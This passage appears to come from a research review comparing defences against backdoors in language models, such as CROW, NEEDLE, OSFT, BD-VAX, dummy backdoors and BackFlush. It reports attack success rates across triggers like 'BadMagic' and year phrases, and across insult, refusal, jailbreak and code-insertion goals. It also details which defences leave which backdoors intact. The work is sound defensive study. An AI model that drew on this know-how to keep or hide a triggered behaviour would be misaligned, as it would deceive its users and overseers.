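In *BackdoorLLM*, however, methods that involve no training fail just as badly. Quantization and the temperature change average 83.03% and 83.57%, close to fine-tuning at 83.82%. Pruning, which also involves no training, averages within 0.04 points of CROW. So weakened refusals are not needed to explain why these defences fail, and the rise of 1.38 points under CROW is too small to show that CROW made the model less safe.

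Triggered prompts are also a poor way to detect a loss of safety, because the backdoored model already complies with about 84% of them and has few refusals left to lose. Such a loss would show much more clearly on harmful requests without the trigger, but the defence table has no figures for these. A direct test of the explanation would be to apply fine-tuning and CROW to the original Llama 2, which has no backdoor, and count how many harmful requests it then answers.

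The closest existing result, however, makes it harder to argue that CROW generally weakens refusals. *CROW* tested its method on a model without a backdoor, using GCG, an automated attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. With a coefficient of 11, the method reduced GCG's success rate from 63% to 29%. But CROW trains the model to be less sensitive to small disturbances of its input, which may just stop the optimised string from working. The model could respond quite differently to a plainly worded harmful request.

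The damage may also occur before any defence runs. In the LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, backdoored models were significantly more susceptible to regular jailbreaks, which did not use the backdoor. A defence that broke only the link between the trigger and the harmful answer would leave that weakness in place. It is unclear whether this applies to *BackdoorLLM*, since half of its jailbreak training data is refusals, which made Mistral safer when there was no trigger.

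### GPT-4 as a detector

Li and colleagues report that GPT-Judge, which they scored separately, had difficulty detecting triggered prompts on the refusal task. This is unsurprising, since a detector that hasn't been given the trigger has little basis for flagging a phrase like "Current year: 2024" in front of an ordinary question.

Li and colleagues describe the GPT-4 detector in two ways. In the paper, it decides whether an input contains a backdoor trigger, but in the toolkit's documentation, it detects harmful inputs. The difference matters for jailbreak prompts because every request in that test set is harmful, so GPT-4 could flag all of them without noticing any trigger. To find out whether it recognises the backdoor, the evaluators would have to give it the same harmful requests without the trigger and compare the two detection rates.

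A detection rate can be turned into an ASR if the software blocks every flagged prompt. Let d be the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags. If detection does not depend on whether the backdoor would have fired, then

ASR with the detector = (1 − d) · ASR without it.

A detector that caught half of the triggered jailbreak prompts would lower an ASR of 84.24% to 42.12%, about the same as with CleanGen. The evaluators would also need to report the share of ordinary prompts it blocked by mistake.

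Blocking suspicious prompts does not help against targeted refusal, because the attacker wants the user to receive no answer and a blocked prompt gets none. The software would have to find the trigger, delete it and send the rest of the prompt to the model, which is harder than deciding whether a prompt is suspicious.

### One model and two shared authors

The results are good evidence for large effects on this one 7-billion-parameter model. CROW brings the ASR of all five refusal backdoors below 12%, and CleanGen cuts the ASR of four of the five jailbreak backdoors by roughly half or more. The results don't reliably rank the five weak defences on jailbreaking, and they cannot show how any method would perform on another model.

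Llama 2's unusually firm refusals may have helped CleanGen if its reference model was also a version of Llama 2. The original Mistral-7B-Instruct complies with more than 80% of harmful requests, so with Mistral as the reference model, CleanGen would often replace a suspicious token with one from another harmful answer.

Two of the five *BackdoorLLM* authors, Yige Li and Jun Sun, also co-wrote CROW with two others. There is no sign that they favoured their own method, and *BackdoorLLM* openly reports CROW's failure on jailbreaking. But developers usually know how to run their own method well and may spend less effort on the alternatives, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

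A comparison of the two papers shows how much the alternatives can vary. *CROW* covers the same refusal attacks on the same model, with the same undefended ASRs:

| Defence | ASR in *BackdoorLLM* (%) | ASR in *CROW* (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 37.99 | 66.41 |
| Pruning | 27.20 | 63.42 |
| Quantization (INT4) | 81.50 | 39.52 |
| CROW | 4.66 | 4.72 |

CROW's result is almost identical in both papers, but the results for the other three defences differ by 28 to 42 points. An obvious reason for the pruning gap is that *CROW* removed weights by size alone, while *BackdoorLLM* used Wanda. The quantization gap is harder to explain. Both papers call the method INT4, yet it more than halves the ASR in *CROW* and barely changes it in *BackdoorLLM*. Different rounding software might be responsible, since weights can be rounded to four bits in several ways. In both papers, CROW beats all three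 alternatives and pruning beats fine-tuning, but quantization is the best of the three alternatives in *CROW* and the worst in *BackdoorLLM*.

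## How the ranking changes on newer models

In both Llama 2 comparisons, CROW reduced the average ASR of the refusal backdoors to about 5%, but it is much less reliable on newer models. In an October 2026 study, Kim and colleagues found that CROW left an average ASR of 5.00% on Gemma-3-4B-IT but 63.25% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, although both models had backdoors with the same triggers and goals.

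### The NEEDLE comparison

Kim and colleagues trained six backdoors into each model, combining three attack goals (insults, refusal and code insertion) with two triggers ("BadMagic" and a phrase giving the year). They compared their method, NEEDLE, with clean fine-tuning, OSFT, CROW and BD-VAX, using 200 triggered prompts per backdoor. Without a defence, every backdoor fired on at least 97.5% of its triggered prompts.

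In the table, capability loss is relative to the backdoored model, and a negative value means capability improved. The next column gives the change in the harmful response rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Defence | Mean ASR (%) | Capability loss (%) | Harmful responses | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | NEEDLE | 1.67 | 0.48 | +3.95 | 0.03 |
| Gemma | Clean fine-tuning | 69.25 | −0.77 | +1.44 | 0.54 |
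| Gemma | OSFT | 29.42 | −0.70 | +5.96 | 0.50 |
| Gemma | CROW | 5.00 | 14.80 | +19.78 | 0.64 |
| Gemma | BD-VAX | 37.58 | −1.64 | +6.49 | 0.73 |
| Qwen | NEEDLE | 5.00 | 0.72 | −3.74 | 0.11 |
| Qwen | Clean fine-tuning | 65.42 | −2.00 | −2.43 | 0.57 |
| Qwen | OSFT | 29.58 | −1.90 | +3.44 | 0.55 |
| Qwen | CROW | 63.25 | 4.49 | +3.55 | 0.38 |
| Qwen | BD-VAX | 27.75 | −3.89 | +1.35 | 0.69 |

NEEDLE has the lowest mean ASR on both models and changes ordinary predictions least. CROW comes second on Gemma but fourth on Qwen, where only clean fine-tuning does worse. The KL figures match the averages over the four insult and refusal backdoors, not all six. NEEDLE would still have the lowest average KL if the code backdoors were included.

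Almost all of CROW's capability loss on Gemma appears on two benchmarks. The average IFEval score, which measures instruction following, falls from 71% to 43%, and the GSM8K score, which measures school mathematics, falls from 68% to 46%. The MMLU score falls only from 57% to 55%, so a comparison using MMLU alone would have missed most of the loss.

The learning rate may be partly responsible. Kim and colleagues ran CROW at its recommended rate of 0.001, five times what they used for clean fine-tuning and OSFT. Li and Kim complain that earlier defences sometimes owed their gains to unrealistically large learning rates. Running clean fine-tuning at 0.001 would show how much of CROW's effect, good and bad, comes from the rate and how much from its penalty.

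### Means that describe no actual backdoor

Clean fine-tuning has a mean ASR of 69.25% on Gemma, but none of the six backdoors has an ASR anywhere near that. It leaves 0 and 22.5% on the two insult backdoors and 95 to 100% on the other four. The full results, in percent, are:

| Model | Goal | Trigger | NEEDLE | Clean fine-tuning | OSFT | CROW | BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Insults | BadMagic | 3.0 | 22.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 15.0 |
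| Gemma | Insults | Year | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemma | Refusal | BadMagic | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.5 | 24.5 | 96.5 |
| Gemma | Refusal | Year | 6.5 | 100.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 71.5 |
| Gemma | Code | BadMagic | 0.0 | 98.0 | 84.0 | 2.5 | 29.5 |
| Gemma | Code | Year | 0.0 | 95.0 | 91.5 | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| Qwen | Insults | BadMagic | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen | Insults | Year | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
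| Qwen | Refusal | BadMagic | 11.5 | 92.0 | 0.5 | 92.5 | 54.5 |
| Qwen | Refusal | Year | 15.5 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 93.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen | Code | BadMagic | 0.0 | 98.5 | 85.5 | 95.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen | Code | Year | 0.0 | 99.0 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 33.0 |

OSFT shows the clearest all-or-nothing result, removing all eight insult and refusal backdoors but leaving the four code backdoors almost intact. Its mean ASR over all 12 backdoors is 29.5%, compared with 3.3% for NEEDLE, but its median is slightly lower (0.50% compared with 0.75%).

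NEEDLE's advantage is that it has no serious failure. Its worst result is 15.5%, while each of the other four defences leaves at least one backdoor above 91%.

CROW's second place on Gemma also depends on a single backdoor. Without the refusal backdoor triggered by "BadMagic", CROW would average 1.1% on Gemma and NEEDLE 2.0%. But a difference that small may not be real. After NEEDLE, responses from the Gemma model with the "BadMagic" insult backdoor match the insult keywords on 3.0% of prompts whether or not the trigger is present, so the trigger no longer has any visible effect.

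Accounting for the false-trigger rate changes the comparison between NEEDLE and OSFT, the two defences that are given the trigger. OSFT has the lower ASR on seven of the 12 backdoors, but only three of those differences, all on refusal, amount to more than a few stray keyword matches. NEEDLE is clearly better on the four code backdoors, and the two perform similarly on the other five.

### Why OSFT failed on code

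The code backdoor fires only when the prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. Kim and colleagues taught the model this by including triggered requests on other subjects, with ordinary answers, in the training data. OSFT then trained the model on 100 everyday Alpaca requests with the trigger inserted. The backdoored model already answered most such requests normally, so OSFT had very little to correct.

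Kim and colleagues gave NEEDLE better data, computing its backdoor direction from coding requests for the code backdoors and from everyday requests for the others. For refusal, they also changed the calculation, because the difference between a refusal and a normal answer mostly measures refusal itself. They had the model process the same normal answer after both the triggered and the untriggered prompt, then compared the activations.

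These adaptations are sensible, but OSFT used the same 100 requests for every goal. A fairer test would give it coding requests that contain the trigger, with clean code as the answers. Until someone runs that test, the code results show that OSFT needs relevant examples, but not that it cannot remove a code backdoor.

Kim and colleagues describe the best competing results on code as 74% and 33%, but this is true only for Qwen. On Gemma, CROW reached 2.5% and 0%, though it severely degraded the model.

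### CROW on Qwen

CROW may have been too weak for the Qwen refusal backdoors. After the defence, the KL divergence from the backdoored Qwen models was only 0.05 and 0.04, compared with 0.33 and 0.27 for the same two attacks on Gemma. Kim and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 5.5, half the value that *CROW* uses for refusal. *CROW* reports that raising the coefficient cut the ASR on a refusal task from 19.63% to below 3%.

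Kim and colleagues also ran CROW in one 16-bit number format on Qwen and another on Gemma, where the first format had caused numerical failures. It is unclear whether this difference affected the results.

A weak penalty less easily explains CROW's results on the code backdoors, where it lowered Qwen's IFEval score by 14 and 19 points and still left ASRs of 95.5% and 87.0%. A stronger penalty might remove these backdoors, but the one used had already impaired the model's instruction following.

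### What the safety averages conceal

The change in harmful responses depends heavily on how safe the backdoored model was before any defence was applied. At that point, Gemma models with an insult backdoor gave harmful responses to 48% and 64% of harmful requests, compared with 7% and 4% for those with a refusal backdoor. This is probably because the training data for the refusal backdoor include safe refusals of harmful requests, while the insult data do not.

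Clean fine-tuning lowered the rate of harmful responses by 22 points on one Gemma model and raised it by 15 on another, so the average of +1.44 is not representative of either model. After CROW, all six Gemma models gave harmful responses to between 38% and 54% of the requests, regardless of their rates beforehand.

NEEDLE's average improvement of 3.74 points on Qwen comes from one model, whose rate fell by 28.5 points. On the other five models, the rate rose by 1.2 points on average. On Gemma, the largest increase was on the "BadMagic" refusal backdoor, where harmful responses rose from 6.8% to 15.9%.

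Changing the model as little as possible, as NEEDLE does, also has a drawback, because it leaves the other effects of the backdoor training in place. The Gemma model with the year-triggered insult backdoor still gave harmful responses to 67% of requests after NEEDLE, compared with 42% after clean fine-tuning, which removed the same backdoor completely. By the usual measure, NEEDLE did only slight harm, because it raised the backdoored model's rate by just three points, but a user would still be better off with the fine-tuned model.

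### A larger model and full fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues trained three more backdoors to see whether NEEDLE works on a larger model and on backdoors trained into all the weights. All three use "BadMagic" to trigger insults and had an ASR of 100% before the defence.

| Model | Backdoor training | ASR after NEEDLE (%) | Capability loss (%) | Harmful responses | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
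| Gemma-3-12B-IT | LoRA | 0.50 | −0.14 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | All weights | 5.00 | −0.01 | +1.34 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | All weights | 2.00 | −1.31 | +2.54 | 0.01 |

The results are good, but they don't show whether the ranking changes, because Kim and colleagues tested no other defence on these models. They also chose the easiest of the three goals, which clean fine-tuning alone removes almost completely in three of the four main tests. The smaller side effects may also be partly due to the training data. For these backdoors, they added 1,500 ordinary examples and safe refusals to the 1,000 insult examples, so the models were probably in better condition before NEEDLE ran.

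### Defences that first add something to the model

Several recent methods train something new into the suspect model and use it to find or disrupt the unknown backdoor. BD-VAX does this with copies of the model. Li and Kim designed it after experiments in which they undid the backdoor training in selected parts of a backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Restoring the MLP modules, which process each position separately, removed the backdoor, but restoring the attention modules did not. Removal required restoring the MLP modules of at least 12 consecutive blocks, or both the MLP and attention modules of four to six blocks. The trigger still worked after the MLP changes were shuffled between blocks. A defence that repairs only a few layers would probably leave enough of the backdoor for it to still work. NEEDLE's success with one direction per layer is compatible with this, because NEEDLE edits 23 of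 Gemma's 34 layers.

Li and Kim report that BD-VAX consistently removes insult, refusal and code backdoors. Kim and colleagues, using the released software, found much more mixed results. BD-VAX ends with a round of clean fine-tuning, so the useful baseline is clean fine-tuning alone. On the Qwen refusal backdoors, the average ASR was 28.75% with BD-VAX and 95.75% with clean fine-tuning. On the Gemma refusal backdoors, it was still 84% with BD-VAX. On the code backdoors, BD-VAX did better than clean fine-tuning in both models, with an ASR of 21% versus 96.5% on Gemma and 53.5% versus 98.75% on Qwen.

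Iwahana and colleagues add a backdoor to the suspicious model itself. The defender trains in a "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger and the same goal as the suspected one, then trains the model to respond properly to the dummy trigger. They hope that this also disables the unknown trigger. To see why it might, they measured the average change that a trigger t causes in the activations h of layer ℓ:

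TAC_ℓ(t) = average over x of [h_ℓ(x with t) − h_ℓ(x)].

For two jailbreak backdoors of the same type, such as two inserted strings, these changes pointed in nearly the same direction from the middle layers onward, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1.0. The similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8 between an inserted string and a trigger based on writing style or sentence structure. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that some of this similarity may only reflect the similar answers that the triggers produce.

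The method was compared with five others on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 99 test prompts per jailbreak backdoor. The unknown triggers were a random string, Shakespearean style and a fixed sentence structure.

| Defence | Random string: ASR (%) | Style: ASR (%) | Sentence structure: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84 | 92.93 | 77.78 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.58 | 87.88 | 24.24 |
| Pruning | 74.75 | 91.92 | 70.71 |
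| Quantization | 82.83 | 87.88 | 68.69 |
| CROW | 75.76 | 90.91 | 76.77 |
| BEEAR | 8.08 | 58.59 | 16.16 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.01 | 7.07 | 2.02 |

The dummy backdoor ranks first by a wide margin. Its attack success rates on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B were also between 0 and 3.03%. The conversation score stayed about the same or improved slightly on the Llama and Qwen models. On Mistral it fell by 0.4 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, which Iwahana and colleagues do not consider substantial.

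The dummy method also works for insults, leaving between 0 and 3% of the three insult backdoors on Mistral when the dummy backdoor had the same goal. But a dummy insult backdoor didn't reliably remove a jailbreak backdoor, so the defender has to guess the attacker's goal correctly. The comparison slightly favors the dummy method, since CROW, pruning and quantization don't use any knowledge of that goal.

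### BackFlush

Rachapudi and colleagues add ordinary data instead of a backdoor. BackFlush trains the suspicious model on an extra set of science questions and then makes it unlearn them, which apparently disrupts the backdoor too. One version, BackFlush-GA, unlearns by increasing the model's error on the science questions. The other, BackFlush-RoPE, turns their internal representation h away from its starting value h₀ by minimising

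1 − cos(h, −h₀).

This loss starts at 2 and reaches 0 when the representation points in exactly the opposite direction. Both versions train on ordinary questions at the same time to preserve what the model knows.

The May 2026 comparison covers seven older defences. The triggers include typing errors, repeated words and phrases. The attacker's responses range from hate speech to false news.

| Defence | Approach | Mistral: ASR (%) | Llama: ASR (%) | Qwen: ASR (%) |
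|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 93.60 | 93.27 | 98.53 |
| BackFlush-RoPE | Learns and unlearns extra data | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| BackFlush-GA | Learns and unlearns extra data | 1.36 | 2.13 | 2.27 |
| Locphylax | Adds known backdoors, then fine-tunes | 13.28 | 27.12 | 22.88 |
| Model-Merging | Combines several models | 20.23 | 25.11 | 27.18 |
| Fine-Mixing | Mixes in a clean model's weights | 27.77 | 27.10 | 35.13 |
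| BEEAR | Trains against embedding disturbances | 30.48 | 33.47 | 30.00 |
| Information Conflicts | Merges conflicting weights | 35.84 | 50.13 | 43.13 |
| SANDE | Imitates the unknown trigger, then applies OSFT | 47.13 | 49.03 | 57.17 |
| W2SDefense | Learns from a clean model | 44.44 | 60.00 | 50.13 |

BackFlush-RoPE also gives the lowest perplexity of the defences tested, at 6.13 to 7.28, compared with 5.50 to 5.83 with no defence. The seven older methods give 8.37 to 16.14.

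These figures are somewhat uncertain because the table and the text disagree. The table lists an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, but the experiment description gives about one billion parameters for each. The ASR of Information Conflicts is about 25% in the text, well below all three of its values in the table.

The test conditions disadvantaged some competing methods. *Simulate and Eliminate* extends OSFT to unknown triggers with SANDE, which searches for an input that reproduces the attacker's response, so the defender needs to know roughly what that response is. Each model in this test had several different attacker responses, and Rachapudi and colleagues themselves attribute SANDE's high ASR to its assumption that the responses are identical.

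### The same defence in different papers

The table below lists average ASRs for defences that appear in more than one comparison. Li and colleagues' results come from *BackdoorLLM* and use the corrected jailbreak baseline. "Mixed" stands for the varied attacker's responses in the BackFlush tests.

| Defence | Tested by | Model | Attack goal | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
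| Clean fine-tuning | Li and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 84.09 | 37.99 |
| Clean fine-tuning | *CROW* | Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 84.09 | 66.41 |
| Clean fine-tuning | Kim and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Refusal | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Clean fine-tuning | Kim and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Refusal | 98.25 | 95.75 |
| CROW | *CROW* | Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 84.09 | 4.72 |
| CROW | Li and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 84.09 | 4.66 |
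| CROW | Kim and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Refusal | 100.00 | 13.00 |
| CROW | Kim and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Refusal | 98.25 | 93.00 |
| CROW | Li and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Jailbreak | 84.24 | 85.62 |
| CROW | Iwahana and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreak | 84.85 | 81.15 |
| Pruning | Li and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 84.09 | 27.20 |
| Pruning | *CROW* | Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 84.09 | 63.42 |
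| Pruning | Iwahana and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreak | 84.85 | 79.13 |
| BEEAR | Iwahana and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreak | 84.85 | 27.61 |
| BEEAR | Rachapudi and colleagues | Three models | Mixed | 95.13 | 31.32 |
| Locphylax | *Backdoor Collapse* | Several models | Several goals | not given | 4.41 |
| Locphylax | Rachapudi and colleagues | Three models | Mixed | 95.13 | 21.09 |

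Clean fine-tuning removed more of the refusal backdoors in Llama 2 than of those in Gemma and Qwen, but not because the tuning was stronger. Kim and colleagues, who tested Gemma and Qwen, used the same number of clean examples as Li and colleagues used on Llama 2, but they made five passes instead of three and used twice the learning rate.

Differences between the implanted backdoors are a more likely reason. Kim and colleagues' refusal backdoors fired on nearly every triggered prompt, whereas the five in Llama 2 fired on 84% on average, and one on only 55%. Kim and colleagues also used a training set three times as large and a more precise rule, under which the trigger produces the attacker's refusal only on harmless requests. The models also differ, and no experiment has isolated the effect of any one of these factors.

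The same name sometimes covers different methods. The two Llama 2 comparisons chose which weights to prune in different ways, and Iwahana and colleagues pruned only the smallest half of the added LoRA weights. Their "fine-tuning" trains the model on refusals of harmful requests, while the other papers use everyday answers. It lowered the average jailbreak ASR to 56.57%, whereas fine-tuning on Alpaca had practically no effect in *BackdoorLLM*. This supports the idea that everyday answers are the wrong training data for removing a jailbreak backdoor, though the two tests used different models.

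### Whose method comes first

New methods nearly always win in the papers that introduce them. Kim and colleagues, Iwahana and colleagues, and Rachapudi and colleagues each found the lowest average ASR with their own method, and *CROW* beat fine-tuning, pruning and quantization on refusal. *Backdoor Collapse*, which introduced Locphylax, claims a lead of 28 to 69% over existing defences. *Plato's Form* (2026) reports that its method, ProtoPurify, balances removal and utility better than six competitors. ProtoPurify learns what backdoors have in common from pairs of clean and backdoored models.

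This can happen without anyone cheating, because researchers rarely publish a method that loses and naturally adjust their own method to the tests they are running. Locphylax went from 4.41% in its own paper to an average of 21.09% in the BackFlush comparison by Rachapudi and colleagues. But they were also promoting their own method, so their result may be too pessimistic, just as the original may be too favourable.

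It is also impossible to say which winner is best, because NEEDLE, the dummy backdoor and BackFlush do not appear in one another's comparisons. None of their comparisons includes CleanGen, the only defence with a clear effect on jailbreaking in *BackdoorLLM*.

### Which orderings recur

The most consistent result is that CROW, pruning and quantization barely weakened jailbreak backdoors in either Llama 2 or Llama 3.1. In Llama 3.1, average ASR was about 85% without a defence and 79 to 81% with these methods. Different research groups ran the two experiments with different triggers, although Iwahana and colleagues used the *BackdoorLLM* software and the same keyword test.

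On refusal, CROW beats clean fine-tuning by a wide margin in both Llama 2 comparisons and on Gemma. On Qwen they perform about equally, and neither works. Pruning beats fine-tuning in the two Llama 2 refusal comparisons but does worse on the Llama 3.1 jailbreak backdoors, where fine-tuning had more suitable data.

Insults are the easiest of the three backdoor goals to remove in the comparison by Kim and colleagues. All five defences brought every insult backdoor to 22.5% or below, and 17 of the 20 results were 3.5% or lower. A defence tested only on insults could therefore look excellent and still fail on refusal or code, as clean fine-tuning did on both models.

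## Trigger types, attack goals and model sizes

Every insult backdoor in the NEEDLE comparison fired on nearly all triggered prompts before the defences ran, but some of the backdoors in *BackdoorLLM* hardly fire at all. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Li and colleagues report an ASR of 5.08% for the backdoor triggered by "Current year: 2024", compared with 65.00% for BadNets, which uses "BadMagic". A defence that did nothing would leave the year-triggered backdoor at about 5%, and so would look better than CROW, which cut the ASR of the BadNets refusal backdoor from 94.50% to 11.65%.

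The 5.08% matches 3 insults in 59 triggered responses, and the 1.69% false-trigger rate matches 1 in 59. The trigger may therefore account for only two insults, which is too few for any defence to show an effect.

The weakness of Li and colleagues' insult backdoors more likely comes from how the backdoors were trained than from the trigger phrase. Li and colleagues suggest that a number such as "2024" has too little distinct meaning for a large model to associate it with the backdoor. But in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the same phrase triggers refusals on 93.33% of prompts and jailbreaks on 92.93%, and Kim and colleagues' year-triggered insult backdoors worked nearly every time.

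A weak backdoor also undermines the best available test of defences against poisoned human feedback. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied four defences to a published Llama 2 model that an attacker had backdoored by corrupting the preference data used in reinforcement learning. The model's jailbreak ASR was only 26.9% before the defences and 28.4 to 38.9% after them, so none of them helped. A table listing only the final ASRs would make them look moderately successful.

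### A minimum starting ASR

A comparison could avoid this problem by admitting a backdoor only if it meets two conditions on triggered prompts before any defence runs:

ASR_backdoored ≥ 80%, and ASR_backdoored − ASR_original ≥ 50 points.

The 80% minimum excludes weak backdoors, and the 50-point gap excludes models that would have shown much of the behaviour anyway. Both numbers are judgement calls, but evaluators should fix them before they see how the defences perform.

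The table shows the attack results of Li and colleagues in percent, with results that fail this rule in parentheses. It leaves out the film review task, which does not involve free text.

| Goal | Model | BadNets | VPI | Sleeper | MTBA | CTBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | Llama-2-7B | (65.0) | (13.8) | (5.1) | (18.6) | (63.3) |
| Insults | Llama-2-13B | (74.5) | 81.7 | (13.2) | (28.1) | 88.7 |
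| Insults | Llama-3-8B | 85.3 | (39.0) | (13.1) | (15.3) | 91.3 |
| Insults | Mistral-7B | 92.3 | (72.7) | (9.3) | (12.1) | 80.2 |
| Refusal | Llama-2-7B | 94.5 | 99.0 | (54.9) | 89.9 | 82.2 |
| Refusal | Llama-2-13B | 91.5 | 90.9 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 82.2 |
| Refusal | Llama-3-8B | 91.6 | 93.4 | (45.2) | 90.6 | 89.6 |
| Refusal | Mistral-7B | 92.1 | 92.4 | (58.3) | 95.9 | 87.8 |
| Jailbreak | Llama-2-7B | 87.9 | 81.8 | 82.8 | 83.8 | 84.9 |
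| Jailbreak | Llama-2-13B | 90.9 | 96.0 | 92.9 | 83.8 | 85.5 |
| Jailbreak | Llama-3-8B | 86.9 | 81.8 | (78.9) | 85.7 | 87.9 |
| Jailbreak | Mistral-7B | (89.8) | (87.5) | (87.8) | (85.7) | (93.6) |

Of the 60 backdoors, 37 pass: 17 of the 20 for refusal, 14 for jailbreaking and 6 for insults. No year-triggered insult backdoor passes. All five Mistral jailbreak backdoors fail despite their high ASRs, because the original Mistral already complied with 83.21% of the same requests. Raising the minimum to 90%, the level Xu and colleagues used for image classifiers, would leave 17 backdoors and exclude every jailbreak backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

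The rule changes *BackdoorLLM*'s defence results very little. Of the ten backdoors in that comparison, all except the Sleeper refusal backdoor pass. Without it, the average refusal ASR rises from 37.99% to 45.37% after fine-tuning and from 4.66% to 5.83% after CROW, but the defences stay in the same order. The rule would affect a comparison on insults much more, since none of the five insult backdoors in that model passes.

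Backdoors with similar starting ASRs can respond differently to the same defence. Zhang and colleagues reproduced two older jailbreak backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a conventional one with a starting ASR of 95.2% and one with a long trigger that started at 97.1%. CROW reduced the ASR to 7.2% for the conventional backdoor but only to 75.5% for the long-trigger one. Further safety training left them at 0.0% and 14.4%, respectively. The two backdoors also came from different training recipes, so trigger length may not be the cause of the difference.

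The 7.2% also differs from what Iwahana and colleagues found on the same Llama model, where CROW barely weakened jailbreak backdoors. To measure the effect of the trigger itself, experimenters would have to change only the trigger in otherwise identical training data, then check that the resulting backdoors are equally strong.

### Do larger models have stronger backdoors?

The effect of size depends on the type of attack. BadEdit, which edits the weights directly, works much better on the smallest models in *BackdoorLLM*. When the task was to mislabel news articles, it succeeded on 98 to 100% of triggered prompts in TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and GPT-2 (1.5 billion), compared with 55 to 86% in Llama 2 (7 billion) and 57 to 65% in Llama 3 (8 billion). Li and colleagues attribute the drop to redundancy, which makes it harder to find the few weights that would tie a trigger to a response.

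This is only weak evidence about size, because the small and large models come from different families and the larger ones are also chat models with more safety training. Li and colleagues did not run BadEdit on the 13- or 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which would have been a cleaner test of size.

BadChain, which puts false reasoning steps in the prompt, has been thought to work better on larger models. Li and colleagues measure how often the model inserts the false step and how often it ends with the attacker's answer. The table shows their results, in percent, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column is calculated from the others.

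| Model | Accuracy without the attack | False step inserted | Attacker's answer given | Attacker's answer ÷ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2 | 82.5 | 8.6 | 0.41 |
| Llama-2-13B | 34.0 | 81.1 | 15.8 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2-70B | 50.0 | 94.7 | 38.7 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.9 | 96.4 | 44.8 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5 | 99.2 | 84.4 | 0.95 |

Even the smallest model inserts the false step most of the time. It rarely reaches the attacker's answer because that answer is 2.1 times the correct one, so the model must first solve the problem. Much of the apparent increase in vulnerability with model size is therefore due to better mathematical ability. But the last column also rises, so larger models seem to carry out the false step more reliably too.

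The trend is less consistent on the other reasoning tasks. From the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to the 70-billion-parameter version, the false step becomes more common on three of the six tasks and less common on three. Between the two Llama 3 models, it becomes more common on five of the six.

Activation steering shows no clear trend with model size either. Li and colleagues conclude that it cannot jailbreak larger models, because the ASR on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was 25.38% with the attack and 28.27% without it. But when the prompt offered two answers to choose from, the attack's ASR was 98.46% on the same model and 67.50% on the 7-billion-parameter version.

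Data poisoning matters most here because removal methods are usually tested against it. Its average attack success rate (ASR) rises between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, from 33.15% to 57.23% for insults, from 84.09% to 90.12% for refusal and from 84.24% to 89.83% for jailbreaking. (Li and colleagues give the smaller model's refusal average as 92.09%, which does not match their five results.) On the 70-billion-parameter version, three jailbreak backdoors reach only 81 to 86%, but these figures appear to come from tests with about 20 prompts each.

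*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) gives cleaner evidence because it compares models of different sizes within one family. It tested Qwen2.5-Coder models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The average ASR rose from 78.63% with 0.5 billion parameters to 94.23% with 14 billion. The paper suggests that larger models have more capacity to memorise the backdoor.

### The sizes on which defences are tested

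A backdoor that is easy to implant in a large model is not necessarily hard to remove. In the best-known evidence on removal and model size, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models tested. If other defences follow the same pattern, tests on small models will overstate how well they work on larger ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested defences on a publicly released 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a *Sleeper Agents* backdoor, which started at an ASR of 93.2%. Further safety training only reduced the ASR to 92.0%, while CROW reduced it to 59.5% and BEEAR and pruning each reduced it to 0%. The 2024 finding that backdoors can survive safety training therefore doesn't apply to every defence, although it remains unknown from this test whether BEEAR or pruning would work equally well on a much larger model.

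Most of the rankings in the previous two sections come from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on a 12-billion-parameter model but did not compare it with other defences there. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* includes some tests on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

Two other defences remained effective as model size increased. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* introduces an inference-time defence that uses a separate 0.6-billion-parameter model to process each request. The defence kept the average ASR below 10% at every size from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, even though the undefended backdoors grew stronger. *P2P* (2025) introduces a defence that implants harmless backdoors of its own, and reports that it reduced ASRs from nearly 100% to below 10% at every size tested.

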